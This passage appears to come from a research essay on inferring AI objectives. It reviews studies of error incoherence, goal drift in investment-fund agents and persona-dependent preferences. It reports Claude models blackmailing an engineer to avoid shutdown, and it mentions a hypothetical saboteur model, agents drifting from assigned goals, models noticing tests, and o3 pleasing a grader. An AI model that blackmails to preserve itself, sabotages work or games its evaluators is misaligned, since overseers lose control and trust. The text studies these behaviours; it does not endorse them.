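Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, on all these tasks. This could be partly because hard questions take longer. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter halves by reasoning length. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups had similar accuracy. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so it matters whether a model reasons longer because it has a larger budget or because that attempt happened to run long.

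As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they became more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors on both kinds of question.

In a separate experiment, the team trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer stepping towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger transformers made smaller errors, but bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging $E$ answers would divide the variance by $E$, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

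Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will often resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They limit this prediction to cases where the training objective was the intended one, as they believe it was for their tasks. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve.

### Random errors and regular responses

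Inconsistent answers can come from a fixed rule rather than randomness. Suppose the apple is always the correct choice for the earlier policy that takes apples in red rooms and pears in green ones. If a researcher treats red rooms and green rooms as two separate questions, the policy is always right on the first and always wrong on the second. All its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If the researcher instead treats "which fruit?" as one question and samples answers in random rooms, 70% of them red, the same policy has an error-incoherence of 0.7.

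This could affect the experiments with GPQA and MMLU, where the researchers put a different random set of worked examples before the question each time. If the model's answers varied systematically with the examples, that variation would still count as variance. Even when the prompt is identical, a randomly chosen word early in the reasoning can change what follows, and the rest may be a systematic response to what the model has already written. This has more chances to happen when the reasoning is long.

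The measure can't separate maximizers from collections of habits either. A model that always answered "B" out of habit would score 0. A saboteur that wanted a program to fail but didn't care which tests it failed could score high by breaking different tests each time. A soft-optimal policy also varies its choices, by definition. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to record what differed between attempts and check whether those differences predict the answers.

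### Goal drift

A goal given in a prompt may not last for the whole task. In *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift in language-model agents, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails from stakeholders and news about competitors then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly told it to switch.

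The drift score is the fall, under pressure, in the share of the budget that the agent invests according to its assigned goal. If that share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. With a plainly worded goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All four models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

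Drift under pressure is compatible with a single objective. An agent trying to please the people who run the fund would reasonably change its investments when they complained. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The prompt told the agents to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted, although their instructions hadn't changed. Arike and colleagues link this to a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text, which makes the agents look rather like the heavily trained rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

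A single reward fitted to the whole run would blend profit and emissions, even if the agent had pursued each in turn.

### How far alignment training carries over

Developers also try to give models objectives that hold in every conversation. If they succeed, training in one kind of situation should change behaviour in others.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models directly on similar dilemmas improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the models' misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.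 According to a shorter post with the same title, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of cases, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

The advice result is evidence against the model having learned only a narrow habit. In training, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so it would have had little chance to learn a rule such as "don't blackmail engineers". Something more general seems to have carried over to the test. But a perfect score on one well-known test is weaker evidence about other situations, especially as models can often recognize when someone is testing them.

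The direct training that Kutasov and colleagues tried didn't generalize in this way, and other attempts to shape a model's character may also change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. How far training generalizes seems to depend heavily on what it consists of, so an auditor can't assume that a reward recovered from one kind of conversation will describe the model's behaviour in another.

### Objectives set by a prompt or persona

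A model's apparent objective can also change with its prompt. In a study of medical decisions, Yamin and colleagues told models how serious each kind of mistake was, then estimated from their later decisions how much weight the models gave each kind. These estimates usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they moved the wrong way in 25% of settings.

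The researchers also tried to predict how much these instructions would improve the models' decisions. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56 when they assumed that a model fully adopted the stated costs, and 0.91 when they used the costs inferred from the model's decisions after the instruction. Only the first prediction is a real forecast, because the second uses the behaviour being predicted.

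Personas can change preferences more drastically. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks as its usual helpful assistant and in other roles, including an evil one. The utilities they fitted for the evil persona correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's. Both personas ran on the same weights, so neither set of utilities could be the objective of the model as a whole.

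They also looked at how the network represents these preferences. A linear probe trained on the assistant's activations predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.243. That is low, but it would be negative if the probe simply tracked the assistant's preferences. Adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task, and subtracting it for the other, raised the chance that the assistant chose the first task from about 1% to 99%, depending on the strength. The same direction controlled the choices of the other personas.

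So Gemma's personas seem to partly share a representation of "this is the option to choose", while each persona determines which options it applies to. But the same steering method didn't work on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and a probe for its usual assistant predicted almost nothing about a version that the researchers had fine-tuned to be sadistic. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a preference common to all the personas, as one might expect if a single agent were playing every role, and found no clear evidence of one.

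A single reward recovered from such a model would depend partly on which prompts the observer used, just as the fruit policy's apparent preference for apples depended on the share of red rooms. If the assistant and the evil persona had equally strong but opposite preferences, and the observer had equal numbers of records from each, the fitted preference would be zero. It wouldn't predict what the model does in its next conversation, because that depends on the persona it has then.

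The observer could let the reward depend on the prompt, or propose a broader objective such as "act as the current persona would". Similarly, a single reward for pleasing the grader could explain o3's opposite choices under different beliefs. The observer could use that reward to predict o3's choice once they knew what o3 believed the grader wanted. But to predict behavior from "act as the persona would", the observer must already know what the persona wants, and the recovered reward doesn't provide that information for a new persona.
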